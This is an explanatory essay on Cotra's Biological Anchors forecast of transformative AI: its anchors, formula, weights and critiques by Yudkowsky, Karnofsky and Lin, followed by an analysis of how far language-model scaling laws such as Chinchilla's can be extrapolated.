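Before any adjustment, the lifetime and evolution totals differ by 17 orders of magnitude. Seven of these come from time, since evolution took 10^16 seconds and growing up takes 10^9. The other ten come from the number of creatures, because all of them together perform 10^25 FLOP per second, while one human brain performs 10^15. Cotra's adjustments raised the lifetime figure by four orders of magnitude and left the evolution figure alone, which leaves a gap of 13 orders.

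The lifetime estimate measures the compute used to learn with a brain that is already very good at learning, while the evolution estimate measures the compute used to find such a brain, starting from almost nothing. Because they measure different things, better biological data would not make them agree. How much compute a transformative system needs depends on how much of evolution's search engineers can avoid by designing good learning methods. *Biological Anchors* describes Yudkowsky as holding that the true requirement lies somewhere between the two estimates and moves towards the lifetime estimate as researchers discover new methods.

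The AI systems of 2020 used training compute much closer to the lifetime anchor than to the evolution anchor, but none was transformative, so their training compute did not show where between the two anchors the requirement lies. To estimate this, Cotra relied mainly on measurements of how much data neural networks need as they grow.

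## How the neural network and genome anchors depend on machine-learning measurements

Four of Cotra's six anchors combine such measurements with the brain's processing speed. The three neural network anchors assume a model that runs at roughly the brain's speed and has as many parameters as current designs would have at that speed. The genome anchor assumes far fewer parameters. All four use the same formula:

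training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's processing speed, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train it. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped, which determines how long each data point lasts.

The formula leaves out the compute needed to simulate the model's environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes Cotra's explanation that running a video game takes about as much compute as running the model that plays it. On that basis, including the simulation would roughly double the total, which is a small difference here.

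### From brain speed to training compute

The formula measures experience in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in a second. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words, however fast the computer runs.

Cotra set F at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain. She explained to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a transformative model would not have to do everything a person does, which might reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten, but the usual gap between human technology and nature might increase it by a factor of a hundred.

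Existing neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra assumed that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. She chose about 30, towards the upper end, because researchers would prefer designs with fewer parameters, which need less data. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would then have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, compared with 1.75 × 10^11 for GPT-3.

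The data requirement comes mainly from experiments by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 on language models with up to a billion parameters. Cotra used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With this exponent, a model ten times as large needs about six times as much data. For the transformative model, the formula gives

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 data points,

or about two per parameter.

The three neural network anchors differ only in their horizons. The short one allows anything from one second to 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32 seconds. Multiplying everything together gives

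10^16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 6.5 × 10^14 data points ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

The medium anchor covers 1,000 to 1 million seconds (about 12 days), and the long anchor covers 1 million to 1 billion seconds (about 32 years). The table compares the product of the central inputs with two sets of published figures.

| Anchor | Median horizon | Product of central inputs (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Epoch AI's guide (FLOP) |
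|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 10^32 |
| Medium horizon | 9 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 10^37 |
| Genome | 5 years | 4 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^33 | 10^33 |

Cotra's medians come from probability distributions for the inputs, so they need not equal the product of the central values. The report was also a draft, and she described its estimates as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released it. *Biological Anchors* gives still lower figures for the neural network anchors, of 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, which are close to what the formula gives at the shortest horizon in each range. A quoted value for any of these anchors could easily be off by a factor of ten from the choice of version alone.

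### Effective horizon length

Language models get feedback on every word they predict. A program that plays StarCraft may get feedback only at the end of a ten-minute game, and a student may work on a problem for an hour before checking the answer. In natural selection, the feedback is whether an animal reproduces, which can take years. If each data point takes an hour instead of a second, training on the same number of data points takes 3,600 times as much compute.

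Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models could learn many useful jobs, such as customer service and routine programming, with horizons of minutes or less, but that a transformative model might need a much longer one. She argued that such a model would have to learn new jobs or research fields about as efficiently as a person, because its training data would not cover them fully. The standard training method, which makes a small correction to the parameters after each batch of data, learns far less efficiently than people do. Researchers would therefore have to use it to find a model with a better learning process of its own, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution selected animals for their ability to learn, over generations that each lasted months or years, so she thought it might take that much experience to tell which of two models learns better.

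The last step is the weakest because engineers can choose what to reward and when, while natural selection had to wait for animals to reproduce. Cotra listed several ways engineers could shorten the horizon. They could train a model to imitate experts, reward actions that people expect to help later (as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth), or train it on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

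A real training run would probably mix short and long tasks, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of the data points take a year each, the average is at least three and a half days, even if all the others take a second. Cotra also tried a model in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks lasting 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years with a share of 20% and 15 minutes with a share of 80%. She was very uncertain which mixture was realistic.

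When she spoke to Filan, nobody had studied the effect of horizon length directly. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* has since reported a test, but only in a toy environment based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* considers the experimental evidence inconclusive and the theoretical evidence weakly favourable. It also argues that training a model on other tasks first can greatly reduce the compute needed, so multiplying by the full length of a long task gives a poor estimate. This is a reason to doubt the long-horizon anchor in particular, because most of its extra compute comes from that multiplication.

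### The genome anchor

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information. The genome anchor treats each byte as one parameter, which gives 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than the neural network anchors assume. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that could build large brains, rather than over the brains themselves, and that researchers might be able to do something similar.

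For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the same processing speed and data formula but used horizons of one to 32 years to match the length of a generation. The model would need about 2 × 10^10 data points. That is tens of thousands of times fewer than the neural network anchors require, but each data point lasts years, so the total training compute is close to that of the medium-horizon anchor.

This model would be unlike any existing design. It would perform more than ten million FLOP per parameter every subjective second, compared with at most about a thousand in Cotra's range for ordinary networks. She doubted that researchers could build one soon, because a design that saved so much training compute would already be in use if it were easy to find. It was also unclear whether current training methods would work on it. She found it more plausible to interpret the network as an ordinary one,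 with the genome indicating only how much of its training needs a long horizon.

*Biological Anchors* objects that genome size is a poor guide to intelligence. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and much of the human genome concerns parts of the body other than the brain. Correcting the parameter count would change the estimate less than proportionally, because with an exponent of 0.8, fifty times as many parameters need only about 23 times as much data. The objection is a bigger problem for the idea that a byte of DNA corresponds to a parameter at all.

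Cotra also compared the genome anchor with what machine learning had achieved by 2020. She considered a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, and assumed a horizon of one hour. If the model had 3 × 10^9 parameters, putting it between a bee and a mouse in brain size, the usual formula would put its training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million, so it was not surprising that nobody had done it. But if one data point per byte of a mouse's genome were enough, training would have cost under $3 million. Researchers had tried to train models of this kind and failed, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. This test depends on the one-hour horizon, because at 100 hours even the cheaper version would have cost more than $200 million.

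### Which inputs matter most

The neural network calculation combines facts about brains, measurements of existing networks, and judgements. The table shows how much each input could change the total if the others stayed the same.

| Input | Central value | Basis | Range | Effect on total (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's speed | 10^15 FLOP per second | Biological | 10^13 to 10^17 | 7 |
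| Model's speed relative to the brain | 10 times | Judged | About 1,000 times lower or higher | 11 |
| FLOP per parameter per subjective second | 30 | Measured in networks, combined with human speeds | 0.1 to 1,000 | 3 |
| Data exponent | 0.8 | Measured | 0.8 to 1 | 1 |
| Effective horizon length | 32 seconds, 9 hours or 1 year | Judged | 1 second to 32 years | 9 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the ranges are not equally likely to contain the true values. Still, the two inputs with the largest effects are both judgements.

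Processing speed has such a large effect because a faster model also has more parameters and so needs more data. With the measured exponent, running ten times faster raises total training compute by a factor of 63, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. Four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain therefore become about seven in the training estimate. In the genome anchor, the number of parameters is fixed, so running ten times faster raises training compute only tenfold.

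The data exponent affects the total less than the formula suggests, because K and the exponent have to fit the same experiments. Raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 would multiply the requirement at 3 × 10^14 parameters by about 800 if K stayed the same, but by only about 12 if K were adjusted so that the formula still matched the results for models with a billion parameters. A later measurement on language models found an exponent of 1, but Cotra's distribution had already given substantial weight to exponents of 1 or more, as a commenter on the forum post *Training compute optimal large language models* pointed out.

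### The weights and the forecast

Cotra set the weights by estimating how likely it was that the amount of compute in each anchor's estimate, or less, would be enough. She put this probability at 90% for the evolution anchor and 80% for the long-horizon anchor. Of that 80%, she gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 20% to the short horizon, 10% to the genome and 30% to the medium horizon, which left 15% for the long horizon. Epoch AI's guide swaps the short- and long-horizon weights, but the total is the same.

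The neural network anchors have 65% of the forecast's weight and the genome anchor has 10%, so three quarters of the weight depends on the measured relationship between model size and data. The lifetime anchor has 5% and the evolution anchor has 10%. Cotra raised the lifetime anchor's compute estimate partly because of machine-learning evidence, so only the evolution anchor has a central value based on biology alone. The remaining 10% is for higher compute requirements.

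Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise, and that nearly all the criticism she received was about them. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would prove right, while others thought that nothing using less compute than evolution would work. She had tried weighting all the anchors equally and, separately, using only the neural network anchors. Neither approach changed the median date much, although equal weights gave quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years.

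The combined distribution for the compute requirement covers about 22 orders of magnitude. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor have 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor has 30%, so the middle of the distribution is roughly at that anchor. Cotra then projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that if the requirement exceeded the evolution anchor, transformative AI would not arrive this century. She estimated the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

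### Agreement between estimates that share inputs

Four of the six anchors, taken separately, give dates within twenty years of 2050. *Biological Anchors* points out that other forecasts from around the same time were similar. A survey of 352 AI experts gave a median of 2062 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had a median of 2052, though those forecasters could have read the report. Some readers might take this agreement as evidence that the methods are accurate.

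Much of the agreement among the anchors comes from how the forecast converts compute into dates. Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Together, these trends increase the effective compute of the largest training run by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The four anchors that give dates near 2050 have medians from 10^28 to 3 × 10^34 FLOP, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude. At that rate, developers would close the gap in about 17 years.

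The genome and medium-horizon anchors also agree on the compute requirement itself, to within about a factor of ten. They use the same processing speed and the same formula for data, but differ in the number of parameters and the horizon. The genome anchor has fewer parameters, which lowers its estimate by a factor of about 30,000, and a longer horizon, which raises it by a factor of about 5,000, so the two differences nearly cancel out. An error in the brain's speed would move both estimates in the same direction, so comparing them would not reveal it.

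The same problem affects comparisons between Cotra's forecast and top-down estimates. Both rely on scaling experiments with language models, and both assume that the results will hold for models much larger than any researchers have tested. If very large models need far more data than the trend implies, both will be too low but may still agree.

A simpler version of Cotra's formula could work without the recent measurements. She told Filan that machine-learning theory had long suggested that data needs grow roughly in proportion to model size, so someone could have made much the same argument in the 1960s. With one data point per parameter, the short-horizon calculation gives 10^32 FLOP, only a factor of two below the result from the measured formula. The exact scaling exponent therefore accounts for little of the overlap between the two kinds of evidence. More of it comes from the shared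 assumption that present training methods, given enough compute and data, can produce a transformative system at all.

Top-down estimates do not use the brain's speed, so a match with one of Cotra's anchors would still be some evidence for the anchor's total, but much weaker evidence for its inputs. If the figure for the brain were ten times too high and the horizon 63 times too short, the two errors would cancel in the total.

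## Whether a biological comparison gives an estimate, an upper bound or neither

Every biological anchor relies on some version of the same argument, which treats the human brain as an existence proof:

1. Brains produce general intelligence.
2. They came to do so through a finite amount of computation.
3. Engineers can match that process at a comparable cost.
4. So a comparable amount of computation is enough to produce a transformative machine.

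Few people in this debate dispute the first two premises, although the amount in premise 2 depends on whether one counts a lifetime of learning (10^24 FLOP) or all of evolution (10^41 FLOP). Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Different versions of it lead to different conclusions about how the compute requirement (R) relates to the biological amount (C).

| Conclusion | Claim about the requirement | What engineers must be able to do |
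|---|---|---|
| Mere possibility | With some algorithm, perhaps one nobody knows, R is finite | Eventually build something that does what a brain does |
| Soft upper bound | R is probably no higher than C | Do at least as well as nature with the same compute |
| Best estimate | R is about as likely to be above C as below it | Do about as well as nature, and not much better |

Evidence that engineers are far more efficient than evolution would refute the best estimate but strengthen the upper bound.

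### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argues that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on three things: the compute available in year t, A(t); how much researchers know about cognition and algorithms, K(t); and a function f that gives the compute needed at each level of knowledge. AGI becomes possible when

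A(t) ≥ f(K(t)).

Forecasters can graph A, but nobody has a good measure of K, and f is almost entirely unknown. Yudkowsky compares this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

On this view, biology provides a single data point about how much computation evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's. For example, supercomputers reached Moravec's figure for the brain in 2008, slightly earlier than he expected, but human-level AI did not follow because nobody knew how to build it with that hardware.

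The imaginary Moravec replies that evolution has no foresight, so engineers with as much computation as a brain should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky answers that supercomputers should already have done better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. He adds that nobody concludes from the brain's 20 watts that AGI will arrive once computers can draw that much power. He thinks the same argument seems more reasonable for computation only because people know less about how brains and future machines use computation than about how they use energy.

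Cotra's forecast does allow for growing knowledge, by assuming that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that researchers will switch to different methods instead of steadily reducing the compute that one method needs. He calculates that, at Cotra's rate, the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play the board game Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016. But in 2006 researchers had only just begun to train networks with more than a few layers, and had no standard way to turn much more compute into better results. The winning entry in the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 separate models.

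This is a good objection to assuming that algorithmic progress continues at the same rate when the method changes. The compute needed can be practically infinite given what researchers know at one time and affordable a decade later.

Yudkowsky also thinks estimates based on very inefficient methods are predictably too high, because knowledge tends to accumulate. He says that in about 2006 he dismissed an estimate of roughly 10^43 operations for evolution, before he knew which more efficient method would replace evolutionary search. He offers his scale between evolution's total and a single brain only as a concession to people who insist on using biology. He estimates that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, had already moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude down that scale. But he considers both ends bad anchors and doesn't expect the scale to give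 reliable dates.

His appeal to the record of past forecasts is weaker. He cites the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report did so, with a median of about 2050. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky answered that past forecasts don't fit the rule closely. A commenter's regression supported Karnofsky, although the fit improved when the commenter dropped forecasts of dates after 2100.

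### A bound from the cheapest route

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees that developers probably won't build transformative AI the way Cotra's calculation assumes, by training one huge model through trial and error on very long tasks. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy first, attracting money and producing data, until some combination of them can automate enough research.

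He still finds the calculation useful, because developers can take whichever route becomes affordable first. If R₁ is the compute needed for the brute-force route, and R₂, R₃ and so on are the amounts for other routes, then

R = min(R₁, R₂, R₃, …) ≤ R₁.

The brute-force figure can therefore be much too high as an estimate and still be correct as an upper bound. Karnofsky contrasts this with climate models, which are designed to include every major influence on temperature to find the most likely value. Cotra's model leaves out influences that almost certainly matter, such as the supply of training data, so it cannot identify the most likely year.

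Karnofsky's reply quotes Cotra making much the same argument in her report. She reasoned that her probabilities would tend to be too low if other routes were possible, but she also saw distortions that made them too high, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI for 2025, because data and testing might lag behind compute, and to understate it for 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

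Karnofsky turned the bound into probabilities for three dates.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he considered reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on extremely demanding tasks, and would have had about 40 years to solve other problems. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed. Karnofsky said he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He would normally put the probability of that at 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof. He used Cotra's projections to estimate when compute would be plentiful, and based his probabilities on his own judgement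 of how long the other obstacles would last.

Data might be the most persistent of these obstacles. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that nobody knows what data or training environments AGI would need. Another answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend $1 billion on 2,000 professionals, each paid $100,000 a year for five years, to build environments and collect data. The first replied that money buys data mainly for tasks that are easy to record, and that transformative tasks may not be among them. If so, developers might have enough compute for a transformative system long before they could train one.

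### What if the brute-force route doesn't work?

The inequality gives an upper bound on the compute required only if the brute-force route would work. In the dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy asks whether its calculation is at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky replies that the calculation assumes the architecture can produce human intelligence, which he thinks is probably false. He suspected that a brain-sized version of the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky also didn't expect the exact GPT design to be enough, but he thought something fairly close to it probably would be, especially with decades of further innovation. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers have also changed how they train them, so this progress isn't a clean test of scale alone.

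Yudkowsky also answers that one can learn very little from Cotra's calculation about when AGI will arrive, even if one accepts its assumptions. An upper bound of 10^38 FLOP is compatible with a requirement of 10^37 or of 10^27. At the growth rate in Cotra's forecast, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, those two requirements are 25 years apart. He thinks people should plan on having at most two years' warning.

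The imaginary Open Philanthropy then points out that Yudkowsky has been inconsistent in arguing both that the forecast is predictably too late and that it is not even a soft upper bound. He concedes that there is "some justice" to this. He now says that the biological method provides almost no information about dates, and that his own model of AI, which doesn't depend on biology, suggests that Cotra's dates are too late.

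The two original claims can both be partly right. Suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers find a route that needs much less compute, and a 40% chance that no amount of compute is enough with the methods they have. The biological figure is then more likely to be too high than too low, but it has a 40% chance of failing as an upper bound. Anyone who thinks the figure is probably too high accepts a weak form of the bound, and the remaining disagreement is about how likely it is to fail.

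The comparison with energy is a harder test, because the brain's 20 watts is no use even as an upper bound. Computers have been able to draw that much power for as long as they have existed. Karnofsky answered that he would take an energy anchor seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more energy, if machines were only now approaching the brain's energy use, and if they had reached insect-like abilities when they used about as much energy as an insect. He also wanted there to be no better measure, and he thought computation was a better one. He and Yudkowsky therefore interpret the evidence from small animals in opposite ways.

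This is a reasonable answer, but biology alone gives no reason to prefer FLOP to watts. The main reason to prefer FLOP is that AI systems have improved as developers trained them with more compute, so even the soft upper bound depends partly on the evidence behind top-down estimates.

### Can engineers repeat evolution's search?

The evolution anchor might seem to avoid Yudkowsky's objection about architecture. If developers could run as much computation as all nervous systems have ever performed, they could search for a working design instead of having to know one. Karnofsky thinks humans can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. If so, evolution's total is relevant as an upper bound, even if it is far too high as a central estimate.

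Jennifer Lin disputes this in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (April 2022). To repeat evolution's search, engineers must first specify a space of possible designs that contains a working design and is small enough, or organised well enough, for a search to find it. Nobody knows how to specify such a space. If engineers define it too narrowly, they may exclude every solution, and if they define it too broadly, even 10^44 FLOP may not be enough.

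The number of possible computer programs quickly becomes too large to search exhaustively as programs get longer. Even if testing a program took only one FLOP, 10^44 FLOP would be enough to try every program only up to 145 bits, or about 18 characters of text. Evolution instead built on small improvements, which works only if a series of small, useful changes leads to the solution. Cotra similarly doubted whether gradient descent could search the compact designs of her genome anchor.

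In an exchange about the review, a critic said the disagreement was over how likely the brain is to have a special architecture that such a search would miss. The critic put Lin's probability at about 50% and Cotra's at 10%, and considered even 5% generous given the history of AI. Lin accepted this description, but said that uncertainty about the probability might dominate the debate over dates and wanted more research on estimating it.

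If Cotra had assigned a 50% probability, instead of 10%, to requirements above the evolution anchor, and kept the relative weights of her anchors the same, her probability of transformative AI by 2100 would have fallen from 78% to about 43%. Ahuja and Schmidt list Lin's objection among the criticisms that would raise the estimate, but do not say by how much.

Engineers may never need to search as evolution did. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that people will design the learning algorithm themselves and use automated search only to adjust a few settings, such as the number of layers. If that works, Lin's problem won't prevent AGI. But evolution gives an upper bound only if a blind search would succeed even when human designers failed.

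### Flight, birds and bacteria

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone could build an aeroplane. But a nineteenth-century engineer could not have worked out from a bird's power per kilogram how much power the first aeroplane would need, because the requirement depends heavily on the design. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had about 26 watts of engine power per kilogram, including the pilot's weight. In 1979 a pedal-powered aircraft crossed the English Channel on about a tenth of that.

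The soft upper bound does better here. Hiram Maxim's steam-powered machine of 1894 had more power per kilogram than the Wrights' and briefly lifted off its track before it crashed. Power was no longer the main obstacle. Sustained, controlled flight followed nine years later, after others had learned how to steer. A bound on power would have helped someone planning decades ahead, but it wouldn't have identified 1903 as the year of the first flight. Yudkowsky notes that two years before that flight, people were still saying it was fifty years away.

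Evolution's search for flight gives a much looser bound. It involved an enormous number of animals over many millions of years, while the Wrights tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

However, flight is a favourable example because engineers succeeded. A bacterium can copy itself from simple chemicals using very little energy. Twentieth-century engineers had vastly more energy and material, but they never built a machine that could do this. The bacterium is evidence only that such copying is possible. Whether intelligence is more like flight or self-copying depends on how far extra compute can make up for missing knowledge, and we cannot learn that from biology.

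### What a sceptic must reject

Showing that engineers and evolution use computation differently is enough to reject biology as a best estimate, but not as a soft upper bound. When a commenter stressed how different the two processes are, Karnofsky replied that engineers might still need no more compute than evolution did.

To reject the soft bound as well, a sceptic has to accept at least one of these claims:

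- The biological total leaves out a large cost. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* makes this case for simulating the environment, and a correction for luck in the evolution of intelligence could also raise the total.
- Engineers will be unable to design a learning method that works, and will also be unable to define a space of designs in which a search would find one.

An upper bound on the date of transformative AI is easier to reject, because the system may also need data or training environments that remain unavailable for decades after compute becomes plentiful.

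Doubts about today's neural networks only partly support the second claim, because the bound also allows for any other method researchers might discover.

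## Scaling-law experiments and how far they can be extended

Top-down estimates of the compute requirement depend on scaling laws, which researchers fit to the prediction errors of models they have already trained. They usually measure this error as loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model with an average loss of 2.2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 11%.

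### The first large experiments

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When they divided compute (C) well between model size and data, the loss (L) followed a power law:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Loss fell as a power law in compute over eight orders of magnitude. The exponent was so small that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The shape of a model, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference to the loss.

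The team also concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models, with model size growing as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. In *Training compute optimal large language models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss.

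The difference matters more as compute grows. After a 100,000-fold increase, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 14 times as large as the equal-growth rule does. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier study erred partly because it used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have. Most of that study's models were also very small.

DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its training took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. The comparison was a good test of how to divide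 compute between parameters and data, but a much weaker test of how loss falls with compute, because it included only two runs of that size.

### The formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, which most later studies have used in some form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the losses due to limited model size and limited data. Their sum is the reducible loss, which more compute and data can remove.

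Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less data. The loss is lowest when a small shift in either direction makes no difference, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

As the budget grows, the two terms must therefore shrink in proportion. If N grows as C^a and D as C^(1−a), then αa = β(1−a), so a = β/(α+β). Substituting this into either term gives

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β).

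The compute exponent γ determines how far away any target is. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it badly, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found when they tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published chart by converting the colour of each point back into a loss.

| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
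|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The DeepMind team later confirmed that its original fitting program had stopped before finding the best values. The published paper also rounds β to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. The original constants implied that the best ratio for a model of Chinchilla's size was about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, in line with the team's other two methods.

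The correction changed little for developers, because they already used the 20-to-1 ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio holds up well even if researchers miscount parameters, unless the error grows with model size. Forecasters of transformative AI depend much more on the exponents.

### How errors grow with distance

Cutting the reducible loss by a factor of R takes log₁₀(R)/γ orders of magnitude more compute. The table compares the published exponents, the refit and a third estimate from *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). Fitting the formula to that study's data gives almost the same constants as the refit, but the study found that a neural network fitted the data better than the formula did.

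| Estimate | γ | Tenfold cut (orders of magnitude) | Hundredfold cut (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published exponents (0.34 and 0.28) | 0.154 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (0.348 and 0.366) | 0.178 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| Neural network in place of the formula | 0.16 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

By comparison, the nine budgets in the original experiment covered 2.7 orders of magnitude, and the reducible loss fell by a factor of about three over that range.

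A 10% error in γ changes the predicted number of orders of magnitude of compute by about 10%. This is a factor of 1.3 in compute for a prediction one order of magnitude ahead, and a factor of about 13 for a prediction eleven orders ahead. The refit's standard errors imply a smaller error than this. If the errors in α and β are independent, they change the distance for a hundredfold cut by about half an order of magnitude in either direction. Replacing the formula with a neural network changes that distance by more than one order of magnitude, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty.

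Uncertainty about the irreducible loss adds to the problem. At 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the original fit and the refit give total losses within 1% of each other, 2.20 and 2.22. But the reducible part is 0.51 in the original fit and only 0.40 in the refit. Lowering the reducible loss to 0.005 would take about 3 × 10^34 FLOP under the original fit (with unrounded exponents) and 1.4 × 10^32 under the refit. These requirements differ by nearly a factor of 200, even though the two curves are almost identical where there is data.

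Even a perfectly executed fit may not settle how much compute is needed to reach a given loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for formulas that matched the results of four real sets of training runs at least as well as the standard procedure's best fit. At about 300 times the largest run in each set, these formulas differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure's error, by its own measure, was 2% to 180% higher than that of the best possible fit. But better fitting doesn't always remove the spread. In an artificial example, two formulas within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

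These factors compare the most extreme formulas that fit the data, so a typical prediction will be closer. Still, the extremes are up to two orders of magnitude apart after extending the formulas by only two and a half orders of magnitude.

### Why the irreducible loss is hard to measure

Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor. Researchers cannot observe E directly, so they infer it from how the curve flattens. In the refit, the standard error of E is 0.03, six times the reducible loss in the example above.

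Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied this problem using models small enough to train hundreds of times. They fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The fit depended mostly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256.

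They then repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs at each size. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because the samples gave very different values for the irreducible loss, E. This uncertainty can even change which of two designs looks better. The team compared transformers that differ only in where they place a normalisation step. The design that did worse in the experiments would eventually overtake the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but never if they shared the same one.

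### When the curve bends

All these calculations assume that the formula keeps the same form at every scale. Two formulas can match over the measured range and still give very different losses beyond it. With the refit's constants, total loss near 2 × 10^20 FLOP falls with a local exponent of 0.047, close to Kaplan's 0.05. Extending both curves from the same loss at that point to 10^32 FLOP gives a loss of 1.82 for the formula with an irreducible loss and 0.64 for the simple power law. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their data, but noted that the loss must eventually flatten.

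The exponent may also change. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* describes many tasks on which performance follows one power law for a while and then bends into another. Its more flexible formula joins several power laws smoothly and often predicts such curves better. But results from well before a bend may contain little evidence of where it will occur.

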